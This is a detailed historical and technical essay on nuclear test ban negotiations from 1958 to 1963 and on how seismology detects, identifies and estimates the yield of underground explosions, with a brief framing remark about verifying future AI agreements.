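# Nuclear test ban treaties and the limits of seismic detection, 1958 to 2026, and what they imply for limits on AI

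## How an underground nuclear explosion is detected, identified and measured

In a nuclear test ban treaty, states give up some or all test explosions of nuclear weapons. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, caps underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it has not entered into force. An explosion's yield is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons (kt). One kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.

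A common explanation of the three treaties is that negotiators banned the tests they could detect and did not ban the rest. The explanation matters for artificial intelligence because anyone drafting an agreement on it has to decide whether to prohibit only what inspectors can check today. Whether it fits the treaties depends on what instruments could detect in each period, and nearly all of the dispute about detection concerned underground tests.

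### Why underground tests are the hard case

States test mainly to develop weapons. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) quotes Donald Kerr, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who called testing "a process intimately intertwined with the design of nuclear weapon systems". Governments have also had other purposes. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, asked whether a nuclear power needs tests to keep its stockpile reliable, make its weapons safe and maintain its laboratories' skills. It left those questions open because the answers depend on what one thinks nuclear weapons are for.

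Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water or in space can be detected from far away. An explosion in the atmosphere produces a flash, very low-frequency sound (infrasound) and radioactive debris that drifts for thousands of kilometres. The United States learned of the first Soviet test, in August 1949, from routine air sampling over the Pacific, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). Under water, sound travels so well that hydrophones can pick up explosions of a few kilograms across most of the deep ocean. In space, no air absorbs X-rays, so detectors can register those from a one-kiloton explosion more than 100 million kilometres away, comparable to the distance from the Earth to the Sun. These sensitivities are for instruments of about 2002, but the physics was the same in the 1950s.

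Burying the explosion deep enough removes most of this evidence. The rock blocks the light and, if the containment works, holds the debris. The United States first managed full containment on 19 September 1957 with RAINIER, a 1.7 kt test in Nevada. Containment often fails. According to Russian papers cited by the National Academy of Sciences, every underground test at the Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya released some radioactivity, as did about half of those at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan. Satellite photographs can also show activity at a test site. A state monitoring its rival cannot count on a leak, but even a contained explosion always shakes the ground.

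### Seismic waves and the stations that record them

The shaking travels as body waves, which pass through the Earth's interior, and surface waves, which spread along its surface. The fastest body wave, the P-wave, pushes and pulls the rock along its direction of travel, much as sound does in air. The S-wave, also a body wave, shears the rock sideways and moves at about 60 percent of the P-wave's speed. Surface waves oscillate far more slowly than body waves, with a period of around 20 seconds.

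Explosions and earthquakes produce these waves in different proportions. An explosion pushes the rock outward in all directions, which produces P-waves efficiently. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slip past each other, which produces relatively more S-waves and surface waves. Most methods of telling the two apart rely on this difference.

The strength of the signal a station records depends heavily on its distance from the explosion. Signals are strong within roughly 1,000 km. They weaken between about 1,000 and 2,000 km, in a shadow zone where a layer of the upper mantle spreads the waves out. Amplitudes rise again beyond that zone and decrease little with distance from about 2,000 to 9,000 km. Seismologists call waves recorded beyond about 1,600 km teleseismic and those recorded closer regional. Teleseismic waves were useful during the Cold War because a state could monitor a large,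 closed country from stations outside its borders.

Regional waves carry more information and reveal smaller explosions, but they travel through the crust and uppermost mantle, the most irregular part of the Earth, so an analyst has to know the local geology to interpret them. The Soviet Union carried out 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk between 1961 and 1989, and Western seismologists documented most of them at the time using distant stations. The National Academy of Sciences reports that when archives of regional recordings from Central Asia opened after the Soviet collapse, researchers found 26 further nuclear explosions, most of them below one kiloton.

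Seismologists express the size of an event as a magnitude. To obtain the body-wave magnitude (mb), they measure the amplitude of the P-wave at each station, correct it for the source's distance and depth, and average the results. They use surface waves to calculate the surface-wave magnitude (Ms). Both scales are logarithmic, so an increase of one unit means ground motion ten times larger, and an increase of 0.3 means a doubling. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. Somewhat more than 7,000 a year reach magnitude 4 worldwide, and about 60,000 reach magnitude 3. A network designed to detect events one unit smaller must therefore find signals a tenth as strong among eight or nine times as many earthquakes.

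### Four tasks, each with its own limit

Richards and Zavales divide monitoring into detection, location, identification and yield estimation. A network can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the next, so a claim that it "can see" explosions of a given size means little unless the speaker specifies the task.

Detection means establishing that a seismic event took place. Modern seismometers respond to extremely small motions, but detection is limited by constant background noise from wind, ocean waves and traffic. To reduce this noise, analysts combine records from an array, typically 5 to 30 sensors spread over several square kilometres, so that the signal adds up while much of the noise cancels. They must then work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, which is difficult. At the prototype data centre for the 1996 treaty, 40 percent or more of a day's detections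 matched no known event, mostly because the source was too small for three stations to record it.

Published detection thresholds depend on a chosen probability of detection. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (National Research Council, 2012) defines its threshold as the magnitude at which a network has a 90 percent chance of detecting an event at enough stations to locate it. The network will still detect some smaller events and will occasionally miss one at the threshold.

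To locate an event, analysts assume a position, a depth and a starting time, calculate when the waves should have reached each station, and adjust the assumptions until the calculated times match the recorded arrivals. Weak signals are hard to time, and waves move at different speeds through different rock, so the estimated location is an area on the map, often an ellipse. The 1996 treaty limits an on-site inspection, in which international inspectors visit the place of a suspicious event, to 1,000 square kilometres. If the estimated area is larger, they may search the wrong place. Analysts also need the depth, because nobody can place a bomb 10 km down, so an event they can confidently put below that depth was an earthquake.

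Identification means deciding whether a detected event was an explosion or an earthquake. The event's location settles many cases. For much of the rest, seismologists compare mb with Ms, a method they developed in the 1960s. Identification needs a clearer signal than detection does. As a rough rule for distant stations, the National Academy of Sciences puts the identification threshold about half a magnitude unit above the detection threshold. At the main Soviet test site, half a unit corresponds to a four- to fivefold difference in yield. With nearby stations, the gap can shrink to almost nothing if analysts have records of earlier earthquakes and explosions from the same region for comparison.

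Without that experience, identifying a single small event can take a lot of work. On 31 December 1992, stations recorded an event of about magnitude 2.5 near the Novaya Zemlya test site. Seismologists took several months to identify it as an earthquake.

A chemical explosion fired deep underground as a single charge produces the same seismic waves as a small nuclear one, so better seismometers would not help to tell them apart. Mine blasts are confused with nuclear tests less often than their number would suggest, because mines usually fire many small charges in sequence, which leaves a recognisable pattern. Proof that an explosion was nuclear has to come from radioactive material, either released into the air or found by inspectors at the site.

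### From magnitude to yield

The fourth task, yield estimation, matters most for a treaty that permits explosions up to a certain size. Seismologists fit a straight line to explosions whose yield they know:

m = a + b log Y

Here m is the magnitude (mb), Y is the yield in kilotons and log is the logarithm to base 10. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is the rise in magnitude for each tenfold increase in yield. Both have to come from measurement. Richards and Zavales report two versions, published in 1981 and 1992, for the principal test sites of the two superpowers:

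- Nevada, in wet tuff (a soft volcanic rock): mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- the Balapan area of Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

For a 10 kt explosion, the logarithm of the yield is 1, so the Nevada relation gives a magnitude of 3.92 + 0.81 = 4.73 and the Balapan relation gives 4.45 + 0.75 = 5.20. The same bomb therefore produces P-waves about three times larger in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. An analyst who applied the Nevada relation to the Kazakh signal would estimate about 38 kt, nearly four times the true yield. Magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kt in the Nevada tuff but only 2.5 kt at Balapan, so a treaty that set its limit in magnitude would have restricted the Soviet Union much more than the United States.

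The size of the seismic signal depends partly on the material around the bomb. Hard, wet or tightly packed material transmits the energy efficiently, while loose or porous material absorbs much of it as it is crushed. American researchers found in the early 1960s that a test in alluvium, the loose sediment of desert basins, gives a signal one-seventh as large as the same test would in tuff and one-fourteenth as large as it would in granite. Water transmits energy better still. The explosion that sank the Russian submarine *Kursk* in 2000 registered about magnitude 3.5 with a yield of only a few tons, whereas an explosion in hard rock would need roughly 100 tons to register the same magnitude. All such figures assume a tamped explosion, one with little or no space between the device and the material around it. Testers can weaken the signal by firing the device in a large cavity, a method called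 decoupling.

The mantle beneath the site accounts for much of the rest. Nevada lies in a geologically young region that plate movements are still deforming, and the rock deep below it is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs P-waves on their way down. Eastern Kazakhstan sits on old, cold, stable rock that lets them through. The National Research Council isolates this effect by comparing explosions in hard rock or below the water table. It gives the magnitude as 4.05 + 0.75 log Y for Nevada and the same 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for Kazakhstan. This Nevada fit puts a 10 kt explosion at 4.80, instead of the 4.73 from the fit for wet tuff. The difference between the sites is only slightly smaller, and on either fit a given magnitude in this range means a yield three to four times larger in Nevada.

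The slope b depends as much on engineering practice as on physics. Testers bury larger bombs deeper to contain them, and deeper explosions convert less of their energy into seismic waves, so the slope is below 1. At a fixed depth it would be 1. The difference between the two slopes hardly matters near 10 kt, but it does for very small explosions. According to the National Academy of Sciences, a magnitude 3.0 explosion in hard rock has a yield of 12 tons under the Balapan relation and 40 tons if the tester used a fixed depth.

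Because magnitude depends on the logarithm of yield, a modest error in magnitude produces a large error in estimated yield. At Balapan, an error of 0.2 magnitude units multiplies or divides the estimate by about 1.85. Analysts can average out random errors by using many stations, but not a wrong value of a, which shifts every estimate for a site in the same direction. Correcting that value requires knowing the true yields of some explosions at the site, and for most of the Cold War only the testing state knew them.

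### Capability and adequacy

Everything so far concerns monitoring capability, meaning what a given network can detect, locate, identify or measure, and with what probability. The Office of Technology Assessment treats this as a technical question, and treats whether the capability is good enough for a treaty as a policy question. It notes that the people competent to answer the technical question are generally not those responsible for the policy question.

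The Office of Technology Assessment compares monitoring a test ban to a frozen river between two countries that have agreed to stay on their own banks. Crossing the ice stands for cheating, and thinner ice for better monitoring. An engineer can measure how thick the ice is and how much weight it will bear. How thin it must be to keep a neighbour at home also depends on how deep the water is, which stands for the penalty for being caught, and on whether there is anything worth having on the far side. A network that sometimes misses secret half-kiloton tests may be enough to deter a country that would learn little from one, but it may not deter a country that would gain a new warhead. Governments have to guess how the other side weighs the penalty against the gain, and the office observes that this uncertainty can lead them to demand more verification than deterrence requires.

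People can therefore accept the same seismology and reach opposite conclusions about a complete test ban. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two main American weapons laboratories, argued in *Seismic verification of underground explosions* that a verifiable comprehensive ban is "a contradiction in terms", because no technology can give absolute assurance that nobody has set off a very small explosion. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment agreed that some explosions would always be too small for seismic monitoring to detect, but held that a complete ban could still serve the national interest if its benefits outweighed the harm that undetected violations might do. The Livermore argument requires certainty, which no arms control treaty could provide. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, another paper from the same laboratory, came closer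 to the Office's position, concluding that political and military judgments will determine how much risk each nation accepts.

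## The Geneva experts and the first detection thresholds, 1958 to 1960

Fallout made a test ban a political issue before seismologists were involved. In 1954 debris from BRAVO, a 15-megaton American test, contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. By 1957 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were discussing a ban at United Nations disarmament talks in London. The Americans wanted a control system before they would promise to stop testing, while the Soviets had long wanted the promise first because they thought inspectors would be spies. In April 1958 President Eisenhower suggested that scientists from both sides begin by working out how to monitor a ban. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that a test ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but he accepted the proposal in May.

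The scope of any ban the diplomats could negotiate would now depend heavily on what the scientists said they could monitor. The scientists had records of only one underground nuclear explosion.

### One explosion and a conference

That explosion was RAINIER, the contained 1.7 kt test of September 1957. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the weapons programme, announced that stations had detected it only out to 400 km. After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km, based on one record from Alaska. The new figure was also doubtful because, as Richards and Zavales point out, the Alaskan record contains numerous signals of similar strength within the same 24 hours. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as RAINIER's, so an analyst with only that record and no advance notice of the test could hardly have picked it out.

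A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told the White House in April 1958 that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. The Bethe Panel also judged that a ban would carry small risks for the United States and large political advantages. Edward Teller, the best-known scientific opponent of a ban, complained that the panel had ignored deliberate evasion. The panel also had no diplomats, though it judged whether the monitoring was good enough, which is a political question.

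The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with American, British, French and Canadian scientists on one side and Soviet, Czechoslovak, Polish and Romanian scientists on the other. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for the CIA, writes that the Soviets argued from simplified theory and the Americans from measurements. One Soviet Nobel laureate amused the Western side by suggesting that the experimental evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories. The two sides still agreed fairly easily on most environments. Listening posts could locate a one-kiloton explosion in the air up to an altitude of 30 or perhaps 50 km, and hydrophones could detect even small explosions in the ocean 10,000 km away. For higher altitudes, the experts had little evidence beyond theory and recommended no system.

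Underground tests determined how many stations the network would need, because seismologists had to distinguish them from earthquakes and had only one accepted method.

### The first-motion test

The method relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outward on every side, so the first P-wave to reach any station is a compression, and the ground there moves up. When a fault slips, rock moves towards some stations and away from others, so the first motion is upward at some and downward at others. A clear downward first motion at even one station therefore shows that the event was an earthquake rather than an explosion. Upward motion at every station does not prove that it was an explosion, because there may have been no station, or only a noisy one, where the ground first moved down.

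It also required a clean record of the start of the signal, which background noise easily hides. The experts decided that the network could recognise 90 percent of earthquakes only if at least five suitably placed stations recorded the first motion strongly. Western delegates also pointed out that an operator could make a compression look like a rarefaction by switching a few wires, so they would not rely on instruments that the monitored state ran by itself.

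### Three networks

The Soviet delegation, under the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up the sound of atmospheric tests. It expected existing earthquake observatories to monitor underground tests. Western experts estimated that those observatories could identify only 5 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more, 50 percent of those above 5 kilotons and 90 percent of those above 20 kilotons.

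The American physicists Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation and Harold Brown of the Livermore laboratory calculated that identifying 90 percent of events at one kiloton under the five-station rule would require about 650 stations. Fedorov indicated that his government would not accept so many. William Penney, who led the British delegation, then proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with an array of about ten seismometers, plus ten ships.

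Penney's network was smaller because it was designed to detect larger explosions. According to Scoville, the Western side suggested designing for 5 kt instead of 1 kt, which by Western criteria cut the number of posts needed from about 650 to 160 or 170. The Soviets thought 130 would be enough but accepted the Western number just before the conference ended. The first detection threshold in the test ban talks therefore depended partly on how many foreign-staffed posts the Soviet Union would tolerate. A denser network could have detected smaller explosions, at least by the experts' own calculations.

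The experts claimed that this network would identify at least 90 percent of seismic events equivalent to 5 kt or more. It would detect underground one-kiloton explosions but could distinguish only a small percentage of them from earthquakes. Between 20 and 100 events a year above 5 kt would remain unidentified, with the Soviets favouring the low figure and the Americans the high one. Inspectors would visit these and a random selection of smaller ones. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1958, reported that each search would cover 40 to 80 square miles (about 100 to 200 square kilometres). The conference left diplomats to settle whether every suspicious event would trigger an inspection, as the West wanted, or whether a control commission would decide each case, with a veto for every member, as the Soviets wanted.

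### HARDTACK II and the missing earthquakes

Diplomatic negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and the three governments soon suspended testing during the talks. In the weeks before, the United States had carried out HARDTACK II, a series of tests in Nevada that included several underground explosions. Richards and Zavales prefer to check the experts' estimates against two of them, LOGAN at 5 kt and BLANCA at 19 kt. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, counts five explosions with significant seismic signals and puts BLANCA at 22 kt.

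The signals were weaker than RAINIER had led seismologists to expect. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, which covers a meeting on 30 December 1958, the President's science advisers reported a maximum amplitude of about 60 percent of the predicted value. Beyond 2,000 km, the first motion was also smaller than expected relative to the rest of the signal. Seismologists re-examined RAINIER and concluded that the seven best stations had recorded unusually strong signals, so they lowered its magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. They also decided that a usable first motion had to be three times as large as the noise, instead of twice.

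A working group of seismologists concluded that the Geneva experts' conclusions about 5 kt explosions actually applied to explosions of about 20 kt. James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, told the meeting that the network's ability to detect explosions had not changed much, but its ability to identify them had.

The AEC responded that detection limits should set the scope of a ban, so that "only those tests which are detectable and identifiable are to be prohibited by treaty". It wanted to ban atmospheric tests first and leave underground and space tests for later. The science advisers, looking at the same data, listed four other options: improve the network, use inspections more cleverly, permit underground tests below a threshold, or have no ban at all. They thought a threshold might lie anywhere from 1 to 20 kt, depending on what negotiators wanted to achieve and how much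 risk they would accept. At 20 kt there would be little danger of cheating, but both sides could continue substantial weapons development.

Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, made the estimate that did the most damage to the prospects for a complete ban. He told Congress in 1959 that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5 kt explosions, with 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. No team of inspectors could have visited so many sites. By the early 1970s, seismologists had found that the number for those two countries was approximately zero.

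Richards and Zavales trace the error to three inputs. Romney assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, where the later figure is about 7,500. He expected a network like Penney's to detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, whereas even a less dense one can reach 3 to 3.5. He also seems to have used this relation between magnitude and yield:

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

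This puts a 5 kt explosion at magnitude 4.37. The relation that seismologists later measured for Balapan, the main Soviet testing area, gives 4.97. Earthquakes become eight or nine times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so a difference of 0.6 leaves about a quarter as many to confuse with the explosion. Together with the corrected earthquake count, this reduces the number of confusable events roughly tenfold, from 100–500 to 10–50. The rest of the reduction has to come from better stations and methods other than first motion.

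Some of the three mistakes were easier to avoid than others. Counting earthquakes required no nuclear tests, but nobody in the West could have measured the Balapan relation in 1959, because the Soviet Union did not set off its first underground nuclear explosion until October 1961.

### Decoupling

While officials were still absorbing the HARDTACK data, Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, presented a theory of how a tester could hide an explosion. When a bomb sits tightly against rock, the blast crushes and permanently deforms it, which sends out a strong seismic pulse. In a large cavity, the energy spreads through the open space first, so the pressure on the walls is much lower. If the pressure is low enough, the rock springs back without permanent damage and radiates far weaker waves.

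Latter calculated that the signal could shrink by a factor of up to 300, or about 2.5 magnitude units. A 300 kt explosion, with twenty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, might then look like a 1 kt explosion. The theory threatened a threshold treaty as well as a complete ban, since a tester could make a prohibited explosion look like a permitted one. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* mentions that decoupling could "invalidate the threshold concept".

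Killian, the President's science adviser, had appointed a Panel on Seismic Improvement under the physicist Lloyd Berkner. In March 1959 the Berkner Panel estimated that a cavity could probably reduce an explosion's apparent yield tenfold, depending on the rock, a much smaller reduction than Latter had estimated. Small British TNT explosions in cavities that summer supported the basic idea, as did Project COWBOY, an American series of chemical explosions in March 1960, though COWBOY pointed to a factor below 300. Chemical explosions could show that a cavity reduced the seismic signal, but not how much it would reduce the signal from a nuclear device, and nobody tested a nuclear device in a cavity until 1966.

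The Soviets heard the theory formally in late 1959, when seismologists and physicists from both sides met in Geneva as Technical Working Group II. Bethe and Latter presented it together. Because Bethe supported a test ban and Latter opposed one, the theory carried more weight than it would have if Latter had presented it alone. Bethe later recalled that the Russians seemed stunned that Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. Fedorov at first refused to discuss it. One of his colleagues then argued that a cavity would have essentially no effect, and another that it might strengthen the signal. Accounts differ on how the argument ended. Richards and Zavales write that the Soviets conceded the theory and denied only that anyone had shown it could work in practice. Barth, who used the verbatim records, writes that they dismissed it as speculation.

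Latter and Bethe were right that a cavity weakens the signal. The Soviet demand for a practical demonstration was also reasonable, because a cheat would have to build the cavity in secret. The theory still made a complete ban harder to defend. Supporters of the ban could answer doubts about earthquakes by collecting more earthquake records, but finding no evidence of cavities would not reassure anyone who expected cheating to go undetected.

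### The Berkner Panel and Project VELA

The Berkner Panel's main task was to find out whether better equipment could restore the network's estimated detection capability to its level before HARDTACK II, without adding staffed posts. The panel thought it could. Increasing each array from 10 seismometers to 100 would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about three, making the first motion easier to see. The panel also suggested placing unstaffed stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions, and expected them to identify 98 percent of one-kiloton events.

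The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* also considers methods other than first motion. It conservatively estimates that long-period surface waves could identify 25 percent of the earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt or more. In 1959 surface waves were a promising but secondary method. They later provided Ms in the comparison of mb and Ms that made identification reliable.

The panel proposed spending about $18 million a year on seismology, when American government support for basic seismology had been about $0.7 million. Congress provided the money, and in 1959 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency began Project VELA, a research programme on detecting nuclear tests. VELA included a worldwide network of standard seismographs, which grew to about 125 stations, and a set of arrays in the United States to watch for Soviet tests. The first array, at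 Fort Sill in Oklahoma, appeared able to detect an event of magnitude 4 from more than 3,000 km away. Seismologists at the time equated magnitude 4 with one kiloton, but they did not expect to identify events reliably below about 5 kilotons.

So the response to the detection limit included a serious attempt to lower it, but the results came too late for the first proposals on what to ban.

### Banning what could be policed

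In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1959), dated 13 April, Eisenhower offered to begin with a ban on atmospheric tests up to an altitude of 50 km. He wrote that this would need only a simple control system, without automatic on-site inspections. The ceiling came from the Geneva experts, who had agreed that 50 km was the upper end of the range in which sound waves could locate a one-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales describe the offer as covering ocean tests too, but the letter mentions only the atmosphere.

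This was the AEC's rule in practice, and the first time the United States formally offered to limit a ban to tests it could police. But the letter shows that seismology was only part of the trouble. Eisenhower blamed the deadlock on the Soviet demand for a veto over inspections, and said he would still negotiate a complete ban if Khrushchev gave way on the veto, on inspection procedures and on studying high-altitude detection. Herter had reminded him, in *Memorandum From Herter to Eisenhower*, that he had already approved the atmospheric ban as a fallback. Khrushchev rejected the offer, saying that the Americans would go on testing underground and in space, and that all tests could be policed anyway.

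In the second proposal, on 11 February 1960, the United States offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water, in space as far as controls could reach, and underground above seismic magnitude 4.75. Eisenhower said in *The President's News Conference* (1960) that the plan would end tests "in all the environments that can now be effectively controlled". Inspectors would visit the sites of about 30 percent of unidentified events, which the Americans expected to mean about twenty visits a year in the Soviet Union. Joint research would allow the threshold to be lowered later.

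The State Department's second record titled *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, for a January 1960 meeting, describes the 4.75 threshold as a compromise based on more than detection capability. A higher threshold would have made it harder for the United States to justify a large monitoring system on Soviet soil, while a lower one would have required many more inspections to deter cheating and given a violator more reason to test in a cavity.

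On 19 March the Soviet Union accepted the magnitude limit and the joint research. It also proposed a moratorium on all smaller underground tests and a complete ban on tests in space, but no inspection quota. In May the Americans asked for 21 control posts in the Soviet Union and the Soviets offered 15. The two governments were now closer on equipment than on inspections, and the number of inspections dominated the talks after 1960.

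### What magnitude 4.75 allowed

A limit in magnitude is attractive because stations measure magnitude, while yield has to be inferred. But anyone deciding whether to accept the limit needed to know what size of weapon it allowed, and the two sides had just spent weeks discussing that without reaching agreement.

At Technical Working Group II, the Soviets wanted to exclude the weak readings from the shadow zone, while the Americans insisted on using all the data. For BLANCA, the Americans obtained an average magnitude of 4.8 and the Soviets 5.1. The later Nevada relation gives about 5.0. Their different averages also led them to different estimates of how many earthquakes a year exceed a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000 and the Soviets eventually 3,000. Each side treated this as a single number, but it depends on the test site. A rough calculation from later figures gives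 about 9,000 for an explosion in Nevada's wet tuff and about 3,000 for one at Balapan.

The yield at magnitude 4.75 follows from rearranging the relation m = a + b log Y:

Y = 10^((4.75 − a) / b)

With Romney's apparent values, a = 3.9 and b = 2/3, the exponent is 0.85 divided by 0.667, or 1.275, and the yield is about 19 kt. The other relations give quite different yields.

| Relation | Origin | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
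|---|---|---|
| m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y | Romney's apparent relation, 1959, from Richards and Zavales | 18.8 kt |
| m = 3.65 + log Y | American fit at Working Group II, from Barth | 12.6 kt |
| m = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y | Soviet fit at Working Group II, from Barth | 6.7 kt |
| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada wet tuff, published 1981 | 10.6 kt |
| m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Balapan, published 1992 | 2.5 kt |

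Richards and Zavales report that the people who drafted the proposal had 19 or 20 kt in mind. Some American officials were less sure. The minutes of the January 1960 meeting give the permitted size as "up to and possibly above 10 kilotons" in rock like RAINIER's, which was close to the value seismologists later measured in Nevada.

In the Soviet Union, the yield corresponding to magnitude 4.75 was far lower than either delegation's fit suggested. The science advisers had warned in 1958 that a 20 kt threshold would permit substantial weapon development and that a 5 kt limit would permit less. The yield at Balapan was 2.5 kt, half the stricter limit, but neither government knew this when the Soviet Union accepted magnitude 4.75.

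An early hint came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and told the Americans that the waves matched those of a 5 kt explosion under RAINIER conditions. Seismologists would now expect both explosions to register about magnitude 4.5. Albert Latter said at the time that he did not accept the Soviet claim, because the Soviets gave no details to confirm it.

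## The inspection quota and the treaty that left out underground tests, 1961 to 1963

When the Geneva talks resumed in March 1961, the new Kennedy administration asked for 20 on-site inspections a year in the Soviet Union and offered the same number in the United States and in Britain. The Soviet delegation offered three. Both governments changed their numbers over the next two years but did not agree on one. In 1963 they signed a treaty that needed no inspections because it did not cover underground tests.

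### Why the West wanted inspections

Any network the two sides could have built would have left some Soviet tremors unidentified each year, and only a visit to the site could show whether each was an earthquake or a test. A fixed annual quota of visits was a compromise between the 1958 positions. The Soviet Union would give up its veto, and the West would give up most of the visits. A government planning a secret test would still not know which events the inspectors would choose.

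In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Arthur Dean (1963), Kennedy's chief negotiator in Geneva, explained how the United States had arrived at the number of inspections it requested. He wrote that Soviet scientists had claimed no more than 60 unidentified seismic events a year in their country, while American scientists thought there were many more. The United States wanted one inspection for every five events, which meant 12 inspections if the Soviets were right and 20 if the true number was 100. Dean gave no reason for the ratio of one in five, and the American proposal of February 1960 had used 30 percent.

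In August 1961 Dean offered to drop the magnitude 4.75 threshold, which would have made the ban complete, if the Soviets accepted more control posts or more inspections. They refused, and three days later they ended the moratorium on testing that had lasted since 1958. In a discussion recorded in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Scoville estimated that the Soviets had been preparing the logistics of the new test series since the spring and had worked hard on weapon designs since 1958. The United States and Britain then turned down a Soviet proposal to ban tests in the air, in space and under water and to suspend underground tests until the parties agreed on a control system, because they would not accept another promise that nobody could check.

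According to Dean, the Soviets went from accepting three on-site inspections to accepting none on 28 November 1961. At the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which took over the negotiations in March 1962, they argued that national technical means, the instruments each state runs for itself, were enough. A joint American and British statement that April, reproduced in HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1962), called inspection of unexplained seismic events "a point of cardinal importance". By then the Americans had dropped the 4.75 threshold, partly because magnitude was so hard to determine, and had got nothing in return.

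### What VELA had found by 1962

By the summer of 1962 Project VELA had results that bore directly on the quota. Earlier estimates, extrapolated from the records of just two years, 1932 and 1936, put the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes at 100 a year above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above magnitude 4.0. Richards and Zavales report that seismologists used newer and better data to reduce these figures to about 40 and 170.

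Instruments had improved too. Seismometers in deep boreholes raised the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five or ten, and filtering the records of surface arrays also helped. The AEC announced a Soviet underground test in Kazakhstan on 2 February 1962, the day it took place. Three months later, several of the new American-equipped stations around the world picked up a French test in Algeria. American officials now expected only 10 to 15 seismic events a year of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union to remain unidentified.

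In December 1961 the United States fired GNOME, a 3 kt device, in a salt formation in New Mexico. Its signals were stronger than those of LOGAN, a 5 kt test in Nevada tuff, which was encouraging for detection, but regional differences in wave speed caused errors in its estimated location. In 1960 the Soviets had proposed that inspectors could search 200 square kilometres around an estimated location and could not inspect events deeper than 60 km. GNOME would have fallen outside the search area. It would also have been classified as an earthquake under the depth rule, because its estimated depth was about 130 km, although the device was actually about 350 metres down.

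Seismologists could correct for such errors where they had already recorded explosions at known places, but they had no such records for most of the Soviet Union. So although having fewer unidentified events reduced the need for inspections, inspectors could still go to the wrong place, and analysts could still dismiss a real test as a deep earthquake.

### The two drafts of August 1962

The VELA results gave the United States and Britain enough confidence to present two draft treaties in Geneva on 27 August 1962, one for a complete ban and one for a partial ban.

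Under the complete ban, an International Scientific Commission would set standards for the monitoring system. Its 15 members would be four from the West, four from the Soviet bloc and seven from non-aligned states. Each country would own and staff most of the stations on its territory, and the commission would add several of its own. An event could be inspected unless its first motion or depth clearly showed that it was an earthquake. Inspections would be limited to an annual quota, which would be the same for each nuclear power. The draft left the number blank, though the Western delegates said it would be below 12 to 20.

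The partial draft was much shorter. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and in the sea, and had no control system, no international organisation and no moratorium on underground tests. It also banned any other explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. The drafters included this clause to stop a government from covering a surface explosion with a little earth and calling it an underground test.

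Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, led a panel that assessed both drafts. The panel estimated that the network in the complete ban would detect explosions down to 1.5 to 3 kt in tuff and 10 to 20 kt in alluvium. Nitze said that the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapon design with tests below those limits. His panel judged detection adequate in the atmosphere and under the sea, but expected tests in outer space or inland waters to be hard to detect.

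The Soviets rejected the complete ban because inspectors could spy and the partial ban because it allowed underground tests. After informal talks with the Soviet delegation, the State Department's *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16* had already called the Soviet position on inspections a fact of policy "which is not likely to change", but the position changed within four months.

### What Dean told Kuznetsov

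On 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting inspections in principle and offering two or three a year. He believed he was meeting an American request because, he said, Dean had told the Soviet Deputy Foreign Minister, Kuznetsov, that the United States might settle for two to four. Kennedy replied on 28 December that Dean had mentioned only one range, eight to ten (Kennedy 1963, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*). Kennedy considered this a large concession, down from 12 to 20, and had hoped the Soviets would raise their own figure in return.

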